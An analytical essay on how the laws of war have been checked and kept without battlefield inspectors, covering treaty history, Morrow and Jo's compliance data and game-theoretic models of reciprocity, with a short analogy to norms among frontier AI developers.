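# How humanitarian law won compliance without inspectors, and what that means for AI norms

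## The laws of war and who checks that they are kept

The laws of war, which lawyers usually call international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how armies fight, whichever side started the war. They protect people who are not fighting, such as wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, and they restrict weapons and tactics. Three principles govern attacks. An army must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property. It must not attack if it expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it hopes to gain. It must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what a building is before shelling it.

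The United Nations Charter, not humanitarian law, governs the decision to go to war. It forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council. *What is International Humanitarian Law?*, a factsheet by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, the Geneva body to which the Geneva Conventions give a role in wartime), states that the rules of conduct apply equally to all sides, whatever their motives. A soldier who surrenders has the same claim to food and shelter whether his side is the aggressor or the victim, and a soldier on the just side can commit a war crime. Applying the rules equally probably helps them survive, because each government in a war tends to think the other started it, and prisoners would not be treated decently if that had to wait until the governments agreed on who did.

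### The treaties

*Governing Armed Conflicts* (Bernard and Quintin) dates the modern system to 1863, when the Swiss businessman Henry Dunant and four other citizens of Geneva formed a committee, later the ICRC, and invited governments to a meeting. Dunant had seen the aftermath of the Battle of Solferino in 1859 and had written a memoir that ended with a plea for an international agreement on relief for the wounded. In 1864 sixteen states held a second conference, which adopted the first Geneva Convention. It covered wounded soldiers and protected medical services by treating them as neutral under the red cross flag. The ICRC is still a private association under Swiss law, although states have since given it tasks by treaty.

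The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 set rules on weapons, bombardment, occupied territory and prisoners. They also created an early form of checking, the international commission of inquiry, which could establish the facts of a dispute if both governments agreed to it. The Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens, who originated the idea, thought such a commission could find the truth and calm tempers only if both governments consented (Braverman 2026, *Fact-Finding in International Law*). Most later methods of checking also required consent.

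A protocol signed in Geneva in 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. Two more Geneva Conventions followed in 1929, one on the wounded and one on prisoners of war. The prisoners convention has 97 articles, and its general principle, according to the ICRC's *Geneva Convention of 27 July 1929* (1998), is that prisoners must be treated humanely at all times. The ICRC lists a ban on reprisals against prisoners and a right of control for protecting powers among the convention's chief innovations. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits to make its enemy return to the rules. A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one belligerent's interests and nationals in the other's territory.

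The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 are the core of the law today, and every state has joined them. They cover the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. *Preparing for War* (Van Dijk, 2022) describes them as a bargain among governments that expected to fight again, while the usual account attributes them to shock at the atrocities of the Second World War. American delegates disliked any discussion of aerial bombing because limits on it might weaken the United States in the Cold War. The British seriously considered walking out over bombing, partisans and the death penalty. Soviet delegates pressed for wider protection of civilians, partly to curb American air power, and kept quiet about their own campaigns against insurgents in Eastern Europe. The finished text contained no rule that bombers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and its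 list of "grave breaches", the violations that states must punish as crimes, was weaker than it might have been.

States did not agree on treaty rules for bombing until 1977, after the wars of decolonisation. Additional Protocol I covers wars between states and codifies the principles of distinction and proportionality. Additional Protocol II covers civil wars, for which the 1949 conventions had only a single article of minimum standards. The ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2022) counted 174 states in the first protocol and 169 in the second. The United States and Israel are among the states that have not joined Protocol I. Customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as binding, fills some of the gaps.

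### Who checks

The strongest right of inspection concerns prisoners. Under Article 126 of the 1949 *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, delegates of a protecting power or the ICRC may go to every place where prisoners are and interview them without witnesses. The detaining army may refuse only for imperative military necessity, as an exceptional and temporary measure, as the Israeli human rights group HaMoked notes in its *Geneva Convention (III) relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*. States gave this permission in advance by joining the treaty, which sets camp visits apart from nearly everything else on the list. But in civil wars the ICRC can only offer its services, and the parties may decline. The ICRC also reports its findings to the responsible authorities in confidence and seldom condemns anyone in public, so much of what its delegates learn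 never reaches other governments.

Protecting powers were supposed to do much more of this checking. Each side in a war between states must name a neutral state to monitor its enemy's conduct, and the enemy must accept the choice. Warring governments often fail to agree on one, as the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia notes. They have used the system only a few times since 1945, most recently in the Falklands war of 1982.

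A formal enquiry procedure has existed since 1929, and no enquiry has ever begun. The ICRC's *Working Group Meeting on Strengthening Compliance with IHL* (2012) lists the four occasions on which somebody proposed one:

- In the war of 1935–36, Italy and Ethiopia accused each other of violations and could not agree on how to form a commission.
- In 1943, after the discovery of the mass graves of Polish prisoners at Katyn, the ICRC offered to help if all parties consented. The Soviet government never answered, and the Polish government in exile withdrew its request.
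- In 1952 North Korea accused the United States of germ warfare. The Americans asked for an independent enquiry, and the North Koreans, who had made the accusation, did not respond.
- In 1973–74 Israel and its Arab opponents each asked the ICRC to investigate the other, then failed to agree on the procedure.

One silent government was enough to stop an enquiry, and in Korea the silent government was the accuser.

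To improve on this, Protocol I created a standing body of fifteen members, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which dates from 1991. If both states in a war have filed a declaration accepting the commission's authority, either can have it start an inquiry. Otherwise all the parties must consent. Only 76 states had a declaration in force in June 2022, and Russia had withdrawn its own in 2019. The commission gives its report to the parties and publishes nothing unless they all agree. In 2015 American air strikes destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the charity called for an independent investigation. According to the ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, the commission offered its services but could not act because it lacked consent. Nobody had used the commission by March 2017, when the ICRC drew up its *Report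 on Existing Mechanisms, Processes and Initiatives Dealing with IHL*.

The commission has since worked twice without a formal enquiry. In 2017 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) asked it to investigate an explosion that had killed a paramedic on an OSCE patrol in eastern Ukraine. In 2024 Poland accepted its help over the deaths in Gaza of seven people working with the charity World Central Kitchen, one of them a Polish citizen. Neither the OSCE nor Poland was a party to the war concerned, so neither could have started a formal enquiry. The commission instead used its "good offices", a separate power to help restore respect for the rules, which it interprets as not requiring everyone's consent. Braverman welcomes this approach but thinks it is open to legal challenge. The commission's rules of procedure treat good offices as a step that comes after an enquiry,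 so a government could object on that ground. The drafting history also weakens the legal case. Delegates in the 1970s were split between those who wanted compulsory enquiries and those who defended sovereignty, and many of the commission's own members believe that the consent rules were meant to keep it inactive.

United Nations organs and courts can both act over a government's objection. By Braverman's count, UN organs have ordered 79 inquiries since 1963, only five of them with the express consent of the state under investigation. Human rights bodies ordered most of these inquiries, and some governments and scholars dispute those bodies' competence in the laws of war. An order also does not guarantee investigators entry to the country, and without consent they often have to work from satellite images and the testimony of refugees. National courts can try war crimes, the Security Council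 set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and the International Criminal Court, under its 1998 statute, can step in when a state is unwilling or unable to prosecute. Courts judge individuals, usually years after the events.

Governments know that these checks are weak. Between 2012 and 2015 Switzerland and the ICRC held nine meetings on the problem, and more than 140 states took part. The ICRC's *Strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law* (2015) blamed the disuse of the treaty procedures largely on their design, which assumes that enemies will agree during a war to let a third party look into their conduct. It added that the procedures cover only wars between states, while most present wars are civil wars, and that the Geneva Conventions, unlike other treaties that protect people, provide for no regular meeting of their members. The proposed remedy was a modest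 one, in which states would meet once a year, report on themselves and discuss general themes. The Lieber Institute's *Improving Compliance with IHL* lists the conditions that emerged from the talks, among them that the arrangement be voluntary, run by states and "non-contextual", meaning that nobody would raise a particular war. States turned down even this in December 2015, as the ICRC's *No agreement by States on mechanism to strengthen compliance* reported. A newer initiative, Humanity in War, had 118 member states by mid-August 2026. It works through political commitments and practical recommendations.

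By contrast, international inspectors do check nuclear material and chemical plants. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons of their own must open their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors audit records, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Both agencies have permanent staff and do most of their work in peacetime, at fixed sites, with the consent each government gave when it joined.

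"Without inspectors" is therefore only roughly true of the laws of war, since delegates may enter prison camps but nobody inspects battlefields. Battlefields are dangerous and armies keep secrets, but the rules are also hard to check. Whether an attack was proportionate depends on what the commander expected when ordering it, and an investigator can measure only what happened. Accidents, unauthorised acts and poor information also make it hard for one side to tell whether the other is breaking a rule on purpose, a problem that researchers who study cooperation call noise. Noise does least damage when the rule is a bright line, simple enough for both sides to see whether an act crosses it. The ban on using gas comes close to being a bright line, but the ban on causing excessive harm is far from one.

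### Compliance, effect and the four mechanisms

Three questions about this law are easy to confuse: whether states comply with it, whether the law causes them to comply, and what sustains their compliance when nobody inspects.

Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused it. An army that owns no gas complies with the 1925 protocol, and an army that feeds its prisoners only because it wants their labour complies with the prisoners convention's rules on food. The effect of a law is the difference between what an army did and what it would have done without the law. No one can observe what it would have done, so researchers compare cases. They ask, for example, whether armies behave better under joint ratification, where both opponents have formally accepted the same treaty. These comparisons can mislead, because governments choose which treaties to join and, as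 the bargaining of 1949 shows, what goes into them. If the states that have bombers keep limits on bombing out of a treaty, a good record of compliance with that treaty is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks.

The opposite mistake, taking violations as proof that the law has no effect, is as common. An army that shells two hospitals when it would have shelled ten without the law has broken the law but has also been restrained by it. Humanity in War counts about 130 armed conflicts in the world and calls adherence to even the most basic norms "shockingly insufficient". That judgment concerns compliance and doesn't establish how much worse those wars would be without the rules.

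As for what sustains compliance where it exists, the usual explanations come down to four mechanisms:

- Reciprocity: an army keeps a rule because the other side keeps it, and answers breaches in kind, which gives little protection against an enemy with a decisive lead, an advantage so large that it no longer fears retaliation.
- Reputation: a government holds back because a breach would cost it support abroad or at home, including what political scientists call audience costs, the losses a leader suffers with voters, allies or supporters for breaking a public promise.
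- Military training: soldiers follow the rules because drill, orders and the threat of punishment have made them part of the job, whatever the enemy does.
- Neutral intermediaries: a body that both sides trust visits, carries messages, keeps lists or reports, without taking part in the dispute, and so tells each side things it could not learn or believe from its enemy.

Frontier developers, the companies and states that build the most capable AI models, now face a problem like that of the belligerents. Each may want limits on AI development, such as limits on training models beyond some level of ability before anyone can control them, but may fear that its rivals will cheat. Verification, or checking that another party keeps an agreement, is weak because much of the work happens on private computers and leaves few traces visible to outsiders. Outsiders rely heavily on safety frameworks, the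 developers' own published rules on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. If reciprocity, reputation, training or intermediaries have restrained warring armies with so little inspection, some of them might also support norms among AI developers. That depends on how much restraint there was and whether the conditions that produced it exist in AI.

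## How well the rules have been kept

Armies hide their own crimes and accuse their enemies of crimes that never happened, so no one can compile a complete list of violations for most wars. The political scientists James Morrow and Hyeran Jo made broad judgments about whole wars instead. Their *Compliance with the Laws of War* (2006) introduced a dataset of wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in China in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow later described the results in detail in draft book chapters for a seminar at New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice, which appear in the institute's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009).

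### How Morrow and Jo scored the wars

Morrow and Jo split each war into pairs of enemies and looked at what each side did to the other on nine issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. Morrow and Jo dropped pairs that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in that war, and merged armies that served under a single command.

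Their team then searched histories and press reports, preferring academic work written decades after the events, and scored four things for each case:

- Magnitude, from 1 to 4, is how serious the violations were. Executing prisoners on the battlefield is a major violation, and failing to house prisoners of different nationalities separately is a minor one.
- Frequency, from 1 to 4, runs from no violations to so many that the army was ignoring the rule.
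- State involvement, which they call centralization, runs from 1 to 5. Low scores cover crimes that soldiers committed against policy, and the top score requires clear evidence that the state decided to break the rule.
- Legal clarity, from 1 to 4, is whether the acts plainly broke a treaty or left room for dispute.

The team also rated the quality of the evidence, which was sometimes thin. For instance, if two states fought hard and exchanged very few prisoners at the end, the team might infer that the captors had killed the rest or refused to take prisoners.

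Multiplying magnitude by frequency gives a score from 1 to 16. Morrow sorts the scores into four levels because a doubled score does not mean the conduct was twice as bad. Full compliance means the sources report no violations. High compliance means the violations were minor, or major but infrequent. Low compliance means major violations were common but the rule still had some force. Non-compliance means major violations were so many and so frequent that the rule had no force.

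### The overall record

Morrow leaves declarations of war out of the main count because they arise only once, at the start of a war. Of the remaining 947 cases with evidence, 41% show full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% non-compliance.

The label "high compliance" is generous. The IILJ draft's table of violations by magnitude and frequency shows major violations in 266 of the 306 high-compliance cases. Across all 947 cases, armies kept the rules fully or fairly well in nearly three-quarters, but they also committed at least some major violations in 522, or 55%.

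Including chemical and biological weapons also raises the average. For most issues, Morrow and Jo needed some evidence before they counted a case, but when they found no reports about chemical or biological weapons, they recorded full compliance, because other researchers had already investigated the accusations thoroughly. That choice is reasonable, but it adds many wars in which nobody used gas. The draft's tables imply that about 170 of the 385 cases of full compliance concern these weapons. Excluding these weapons lowers the share of full compliance from 41% to about 29%.

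Morrow's finished book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), finds the best and worst compliance on the same issues as the draft, and Morrow again calls the record mixed. The book also discusses changes to the list of wars behind the dataset, so the draft's percentages are best treated as approximate.

### Which rules held best

The differences between issues are larger than any other difference Morrow found. The table below follows the ranking from his statistical model, which adjusts for other conditions such as the intensity of the war. The figures beside each issue are unadjusted, so conduct at sea and aerial bombing look slightly out of order. The combined score is the sum of the two enemies' compliance levels, each rated from 1 (full compliance) to 4 (non-compliance).

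| Issue, best record first | Pairs of enemies | Pairs in which at least one side broke the rules | Average combined score (2 is best, 8 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23% | 2.49 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 62% | 3.29 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 76% | 3.56 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 75% | 3.39 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 97% | 4.18 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 97% | 4.24 |
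| Prisoners of war | 85 | 93% | 4.64 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 98% | 5.09 |

The percentages for the last four issues rest partly on an assumption. When Morrow and Jo had evidence about only one side of a pair, they assumed the other side had committed some violations, reasoning that even the best-disciplined armies do.

Morrow explains the ranking by who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it. Ceasefires, bombing and conduct at sea depend mainly on local commanders, pilots and ship captains, who are fewer than ordinary soldiers and easier to supervise. But anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. Crimes by individuals also make it harder to tell whether a state intended a violation, and so harder to defend the rule by threatening retaliation. Morrow's published article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007),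 also reports that rules rank lower when individuals have more scope to break them.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on eight issues that also differ in other ways. Civilians usually cannot retaliate, as Morrow points out, and states may have had other reasons not to use gas. The ranking does count against one simple alternative, that states comply best where the treaties are most developed. No treaty on aerial bombing was in force in any of these wars, so Morrow and Jo scored it against drafts that states never adopted. Compliance still ranks higher for bombing than for the treatment of prisoners, which had a detailed convention from 1929.

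Some of the good conduct on bombing, however, was due to military weakness. Morrow lists Ethiopia against Italy in the 1930s, North Korea against the United Nations forces, and North Vietnam against the United States as compliant sides facing enemies that bombed heavily. All three had some aircraft but little capacity for a bombing campaign, so their compliance is weak evidence that the rule restrained them.

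### Soldiers' crimes and government policy

The draft's comparison of individual and state violations covers only the 562 cases in which an army broke the rules. In 281 of them, soldiers acted against policy, and in the other 281 the state had decided, or probably decided, on the violations. This complicates the view, which Morrow's explanation might suggest, that undisciplined soldiers are the main problem.

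| Level of compliance | Soldiers acted against policy | The state decided on the violations |
|---|---|---|
| High | 67% | 42% |
| Low | 32% | 37% |
| Non-compliance | 1% | 20% |

Of the 61 cases of non-compliance, 57 were state policy. Individual soldiers' opportunities to break rules may explain why armies break some of them in almost every war, but they don't explain the worst conduct, which governments nearly always chose. The scoring may have inflated the count of 57, since a researcher who finds thousands of similar killings will more readily infer that someone ordered them. But this bias would have to be very large to produce 57 out of 61.

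A rule that only commanders can break spares the two sides a steady flow of small violations, but it still fails if a government decides that breaking it is worthwhile.

### Whether treaty members kill fewer civilians

None of these figures establishes that the treaties caused any restraint. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco tested this directly in *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006) for the treatment of civilians, the issue at the bottom of Morrow's ranking. They examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer enemy civilians than countries that had not. The result was the same for democracies that had joined, and for wars in which both sides had joined.

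The kind of war did predict how many civilians states killed. They killed significantly more in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars for expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues conclude that armies target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. On this account, a treaty has little influence over a government that thinks it can shorten the war by killing civilians.

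Morrow, by contrast, concludes that treaties do affect conduct. The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of research on whether states keep treaties, Simmons (2010) notes that Morrow's data partly support Valentino and colleagues' finding on civilians, since Morrow also finds the treatment of civilians especially bad. Valentino and colleagues studied one kind of violation, while Morrow's general results combine eight issues.

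In Morrow's raw data, too, ratification made almost no difference to compliance. States that had ratified the most recent treaty on an issue complied fully in 41% of cases, compared with 40% for states that had not. Compliance was only slightly better when both sides had ratified. It was full in 42% of those cases, compared with 39% of the others, and fell into the two worst levels in 23%, compared with 30%.

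Morrow's effect works mainly through reciprocity. When both enemies have ratified a treaty, their conduct matches more closely, but averages can conceal this. Suppose that without a treaty every army behaves moderately badly, whatever its enemy does, and that with a treaty both sides keep the rule in half the wars and both break it in the other half. The average could be the same in both situations, even though the treaty had changed what nearly every army did. Such a treaty would not reduce the number of civilians killed overall, which is the outcome Valentino and colleagues measured.

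Morrow does claim that, on average, full compliance is more likely when both sides have ratified, after controlling for the issue, the balance of power and the enemy's conduct. The IILJ draft describes this deterrent effect as noticeable but not strong.

States ratified treaties more often on the issues where compliance is hardest, so a raw comparison tends to compare treaty members on hard issues with non-members on easier ones. Four hard issues (civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property) made up 60% of the pairs in which both enemies had ratified, but only 28% of those in which neither had. Within these four issues, the average combined score was 4.40 when both enemies had ratified and 5.09 when neither had, a modest difference in favour of the treaties.

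The draft reports a similar but much less convincing difference on the four easier issues. Both enemies complied fully in 57% of the pairs with joint ratification and in 37% of the pairs in which neither had ratified. There was no bombing treaty to ratify, so all 80 bombing pairs are in the group without ratification and make up two-thirds of it. Without them, that group's rate of full compliance rises to about 62%, and the advantage of joint ratification disappears. Most of the apparent treaty effect on these issues is therefore a difference between bombing and the other issues.

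Valentino and colleagues found that civilian deaths depend on an army's strategy and not on its treaty membership. Simmons suggests that membership could also matter by influencing the choice of strategy. If members were less willing to starve a city under siege, an analysis that treats the siege as a separate cause would hide the law's contribution. Simmons offers this as a possibility for researchers to examine and gives no evidence that it happened.

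### The selection problem

Both studies face what researchers call the selection problem, because states choose which treaties to ratify. A government may accept a rule because it already intends to follow it, or refuse one because it expects to break it. Members would then behave better than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Simmons notes that nearly all work on treaties has this problem, and that the statistical remedies are "highly imperfect".

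Japan, for example, changed its policy on prisoners between the world wars, signed the 1929 prisoners convention without ratifying it, and then abused prisoners in the Second World War. The policy change could explain both the failure to ratify and the abuse.

The German prison camps of the same war may be weaker evidence for the treaties than their death rates suggest. The legal scholar Adam Chilton uses the camps to illustrate Morrow's argument in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book. About 4% of Germany's prisoners from the Western powers died in captivity, compared with 57% of its Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, and the Soviet Union had not. But Soviet ratification might have changed very little, because Hitler rejected Soviet overtures to observe the older Hague rules on prisoners and, according to Morrow, had no intention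 of following the Geneva Convention in the east.

Selection also makes one of Morrow's more striking results hard to interpret. Democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better than other states, while democracies that had not ratified behaved worst of all. Bombing accounts for about a third of the non-ratifiers' poor record, since democracies ran most of the large bombing campaigns. The pattern is equally consistent with democracies taking their legal promises seriously and with democracies refusing to sign rules they expect to break. They could also keep unwelcome rules out of the text, as the bargaining of 1949 showed.

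In Morrow's theory, the treaties work partly through selection. By ratifying, a state shows other governments what it is prepared to accept, and an enemy that believes this signal has a reason to hold back too. A treaty could then reduce violence without changing what any government wanted, as long as unwilling states reveal themselves by staying out. Chilton sees a problem with this today, because 196 countries have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Membership therefore no longer separates willing states from unwilling ones, and what a government revealed by joining decades ago is out of date.

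A cleaner test would need governments that joined treaties or stayed out by chance, and there are none. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, a later survey experiment, says that research on the question has produced conflicting results and that the limits of observational studies have stalled progress. The evidence so far links joint ratification to modestly better compliance on some issues, but it is quite uncertain how much of the improvement the treaties caused. The evidence does not support the idea that joining a treaty, by itself, has protected civilians from deliberate killing.

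### What the data leave out

The Morrow and Jo dataset gives each case a single score for an entire war, so it can show that two enemies behaved similarly but not the order in which they committed violations. Morrow collected the dates of first violations to help establish that order. The scores are also the research team's broad judgments, not legal findings, so they are little help with contested questions such as whether a particular attack was proportionate. Hidden crimes probably make compliance look better than it was. Chilton adds that even readers with statistical training will struggle to follow how Morrow tested each hypothesis.

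The most serious gap in the data is civil war, the most common kind of war today. Both datasets cover only wars between states, in which each side has a government that can ratify a treaty and an army that can usually retaliate. Rebel groups cannot ratify the Geneva Conventions, and many lack the central command that Morrow's explanation of the better-kept rules depends on. Morrow and Jo's data also stop in 1991, and Valentino and colleagues' in 2003, so neither can show whether compliance has since improved or, as many observers of current wars believe, worsened.

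## How the threat of retaliation holds armies to the rules

Morrow bases his account of reciprocity on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Soldiers may break a rule on their own initiative even when their government wants to keep it, so Morrow builds separate games for soldiers who meet on the battlefield, for an army and its own soldiers, and for the two governments.

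### Soldier against soldier

*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) describes a game in which soldiers from two opposing armies are paired at random. Each soldier decides whether to keep or break a rule without knowing what the other will do, as when a rifleman must decide whether to accept a surrender that could be a trick. If both soldiers keep the rule, each scores 0, and if both break it, each scores −1. A soldier who breaks it alone gains T, the temptation, and his victim scores −V, where V is the victim's vulnerability. Temptation is high when a soldier can loot, and vulnerability is high when his own life is at stake, such as when he surrenders or lies wounded. The armies are so large that two soldiers will almost never meet again, so neither can punish the other later.

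An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a soldier expects a share p of enemy soldiers to break the rule, and his own reluctance to break it is worth c. Breaking the rule brings him T(1 − p) − p − c on average, while keeping it brings him −pV. He therefore breaks it if

T(1 − p) + p(V − 1) > c.

With T = 0.2, V = 3 and c = 1, the two sides of this expression are equal when p is about 0.44. This soldier's reluctance is five times as strong as the temptation, so he would never harm an enemy he believed to be harmless. He keeps the rule if he expects 40% of the enemy to break it, but with the same character and orders he breaks it to protect himself if he expects 50% to.

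In Morrow's version, a soldier's reluctance to break the rule counts only when the enemy he faces has kept it. With the same numbers, that lowers the tipping point from 0.44 to about 0.29.

Real soldiers differ in how reluctant they are to break a rule, and a minority who break it can be enough to make the rest do the same. Suppose T stays at 0.2 and V at 3 in the formula above, but reluctance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both armies. The least reluctant 20% break the rule even if everybody expects perfect conduct. Once soldiers learn to expect that 20%, self-protection raises the share to 56%, and once they expect 56%, everyone breaks it.

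Restraint is more durable when the stakes are lower. With T = 0.1 and V = 1.2, Morrow's equations allow three outcomes in which everyone's expectations prove correct. Either about 13% of soldiers break the rule, about 77% do, or all of them do. A small change in expectations would move both armies from the middle outcome towards one of the other two, either of which can last with the same soldiers and weapons. In this model, a treaty helps by setting both armies' expectations before the fighting starts. A government that wants its soldiers to commit violations would not want a treaty to create an expectation of restraint, and Morrow suggests that this is one reason such governments refuse to ratify.

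### An army and its own soldiers

A government that wants its soldiers to keep the rules can watch them and punish offenders. In Morrow's second game, watching soldiers costs money, and the army loses the use of every soldier it convicts. A soldier breaks the rule if the temptation outweighs his reluctance and the risk of punishment combined.

If watching soldiers takes few enough resources, the government's best choice is to watch closely enough to deter them all, which leaves nobody to punish. Otherwise, it should not watch at all. Watching at a level in between is never best, because the government uses resources and still loses the soldiers it catches. Real armies discipline some soldiers and miss others, so the result is best read as a reason why discipline tends to be either serious or nominal.

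This matters for retaliation because the enemy sees only the violations and can't easily tell a government that ordered them from one that decided discipline was too much trouble. Retaliation may work better against the second kind of government, which can respond by tightening discipline, whereas a government that chose to break the rule has presumably already taken the enemy's reaction into account. The IILJ draft offers weak evidence for this. Armies responded to crimes by individual soldiers at least as strongly as to crimes of state policy, though the difference was not significant.

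### State against state

The third game represents the state of a war as a position on a line, with total victory for one side at each end. Each battle moves the war one step toward one end, and either government can give up when fighting on is no longer worth it. Violations raise a side's chance of winning the next battle, but they also increase the harm to both sides. A government orders violations when the benefit outweighs the added harm to its own side, and that benefit depends on how much better off it would be winning the next battle than losing it.

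Threats of retaliation are useful only in wars where each government would gain by breaking a rule alone, but both would be worse off if both broke it. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. If neither government gains from violations, both will hold back without any agreement. If only one gains, its enemy can't make a believable threat, because retaliating would hurt the enemy itself more than it helped.

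Even then, the agreement is hardest to keep when one side is a single battle away from victory. A better chance of winning that battle is worth most to that side, and if it wins, the enemy will have no later battle in which to retaliate. A stronger side is also harder to restrain, because it is more likely to win the war before the enemy can retaliate.

Morrow's condition for restraint contains many quantities that nobody can measure. A simpler calculation, standard in the theory of repeated games, gives a feel for how much detection an agreement needs. Suppose two states face the same choice round after round, with the payoffs above. Each keeps the rule until it detects a violation, and from the next round on both break it for good. Let q be the chance that a state detects a violation, and let d be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. A government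 that breaks the rule gains T now. With probability q, it then loses 1 in every later round, and those losses are worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Restraint therefore holds if

T ≤ q · d/(1 − d).

Suppose T = 0.5 and d = 0.9. The future losses then add up to 9, so a chance of detection of about 6% is enough to deter cheating. The same condition applies to a government that hopes to keep cheating until it is caught, because every round carries the same risk.

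So restraint can hold even when detection is poor, but that depends on the other numbers. The weight d can be read as the chance of another round. At 0.9, the states expect about ten rounds. If d falls to 0.5 because both expect the war to end soon, the detection rate has to be at least 50%. At 0.3, even certain detection isn't enough to sustain restraint.

The condition also assumes that retaliation does serious harm. Suppose one side has such a decisive lead that the enemy's retaliation lowers its payoff by 0.05 per round instead of 1. With d back at 0.9, its future losses add up to 0.45, less than the 0.5 it gains by breaking the rule, so even certain detection would not restrain it.

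### False alarms

So far the calculation assumes that a state never sees a violation that did not happen. In war, noise makes such mistakes common.

Suppose that any alarm, true or false, ends restraint permanently. If false alarms occur in 1% of rounds, restraint lasts about 100 rounds on average, and if they occur in 10%, it lasts about 10. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show that two governments can both want to keep a rule and still lose it quickly.

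False alarms also make deliberate cheating harder to deter, because a government has less to lose by breaking an agreement that will probably collapse soon anyway. With T = 0.5, d = 0.9 and false alarms in 10% of rounds, a real violation has to raise an alarm about 21% of the time to deter cheating, compared with 6% without false alarms.

States can respond less harshly, for example by retaliating only after two alarms in a row. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this would allow about 110 rounds of restraint instead of 10. But an isolated violation would then go almost unpunished. Morrow describes the same choice in the IILJ draft. A large response may look to the enemy like a new violation and start a spiral of retaliation, while no response may leave the enemy's commanders with little reason to control their troops. Bright-line rules make this choice easier because they leave fewer disputed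 acts that could be mistaken for deliberate violations.

### Evidence from wars between states

Morrow tested these ideas in the 2009 draft, on the scores he and Jo had given to each side's conduct.

Enemies tend to behave alike. In 54% of the 533 pairs of enemies in the IILJ draft's table, both sides have the same level of compliance, out of four, and in 93% they are no more than one level apart. The table's totals imply that about a third of pairs would match if the two sides' conduct were unrelated. Some of the extra matching has nothing to do with retaliation, because enemies fight the same war over the same ground, and on some issues nearly everyone behaves well. Morrow's statistical model adjusts for the issue and the intensity of the war. Because each side influences the other, the model also replaces the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other facts about the enemy.

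Reciprocity still appears after these adjustments, but it is loose. When both sides have ratified the treaty, one side's shift from full compliance to non-compliance lowers the other's compliance by about one level. Morrow concludes that reciprocity here "is not a tit-for-tat process".

In the draft, responses to violations are 28 to 162% stronger under joint ratification than in other cases. Almost all of that range comes from the choice of comparison. According to a footnote, responses under joint ratification were 26% stronger for democracies, and 43% stronger for other states, than when neither side had ratified. The draft does not explain why the text has 28% and the footnote 26%. The much larger figures, 162% and 117%, come from comparing joint ratification with cases in which only the responding state had ratified. States in that position retaliated least.

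In the raw data, enemies matched each other's compliance no more closely when both had ratified a treaty than when neither had. The average gap between their compliance levels was 0.50 in both situations, and 0.66 when only one side had ratified. The claim that a shared treaty strengthens reciprocity more than no treaty therefore rests on Morrow's statistical adjustments. The claim is plausible, because states ratified more often on the issues where compliance is hardest, but the evidence for it is weaker than "up to 162%" suggests.

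The model also predicts that a state which stands to gain from breaking a rule will do so at once, since each day of waiting loses it part of the gain. First violations did come early. The daily risk of one fell by more than a third in the first ten days of a war, by more than half in the first month, and to about an eighth of its starting level within a year. But undisciplined soldiers who commit crimes as soon as they have the chance could also produce this pattern. Morrow tried to separate the two explanations by examining 17 cases in which a state committed frequent major violations unexpectedly early. He judged that in at least 11 of them, the violator stood to gain even if its enemy retaliated. In August 1914, for instance, France interned about 45,000 German and Austrian civilians, when far fewer French citizens lived in the enemy countries.

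The model also failed to predict who commits first violations late in a war. It implies that the winning side should, to finish the war, while the common view is that desperate losers do. Morrow found nine serious first violations after at least a year of fighting. The violator was clearly winning in none of them and clearly losing in only one. In five, neither side was winning.

Morrow estimates that after one side's first violation, the other side committed one of its own within five days in about five-sixths of cases, and within a month in 95%. He warns that this does not show that the second violations were deliberate retaliation. When the team knew only the month of a violation, they dated it to the last day of that month, which can make two unconnected events look like an action and a quick response. The figures also come from a fitted curve, not a simple count. They imply that the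 other side nearly always followed with a violation, which is hard to reconcile with another table in the draft. Of 398 pairs in which at least one side broke the rules, the other side committed no violation in 121. The two analyses cover somewhat different cases, but it seems safer to conclude only that responses were quick when they came.

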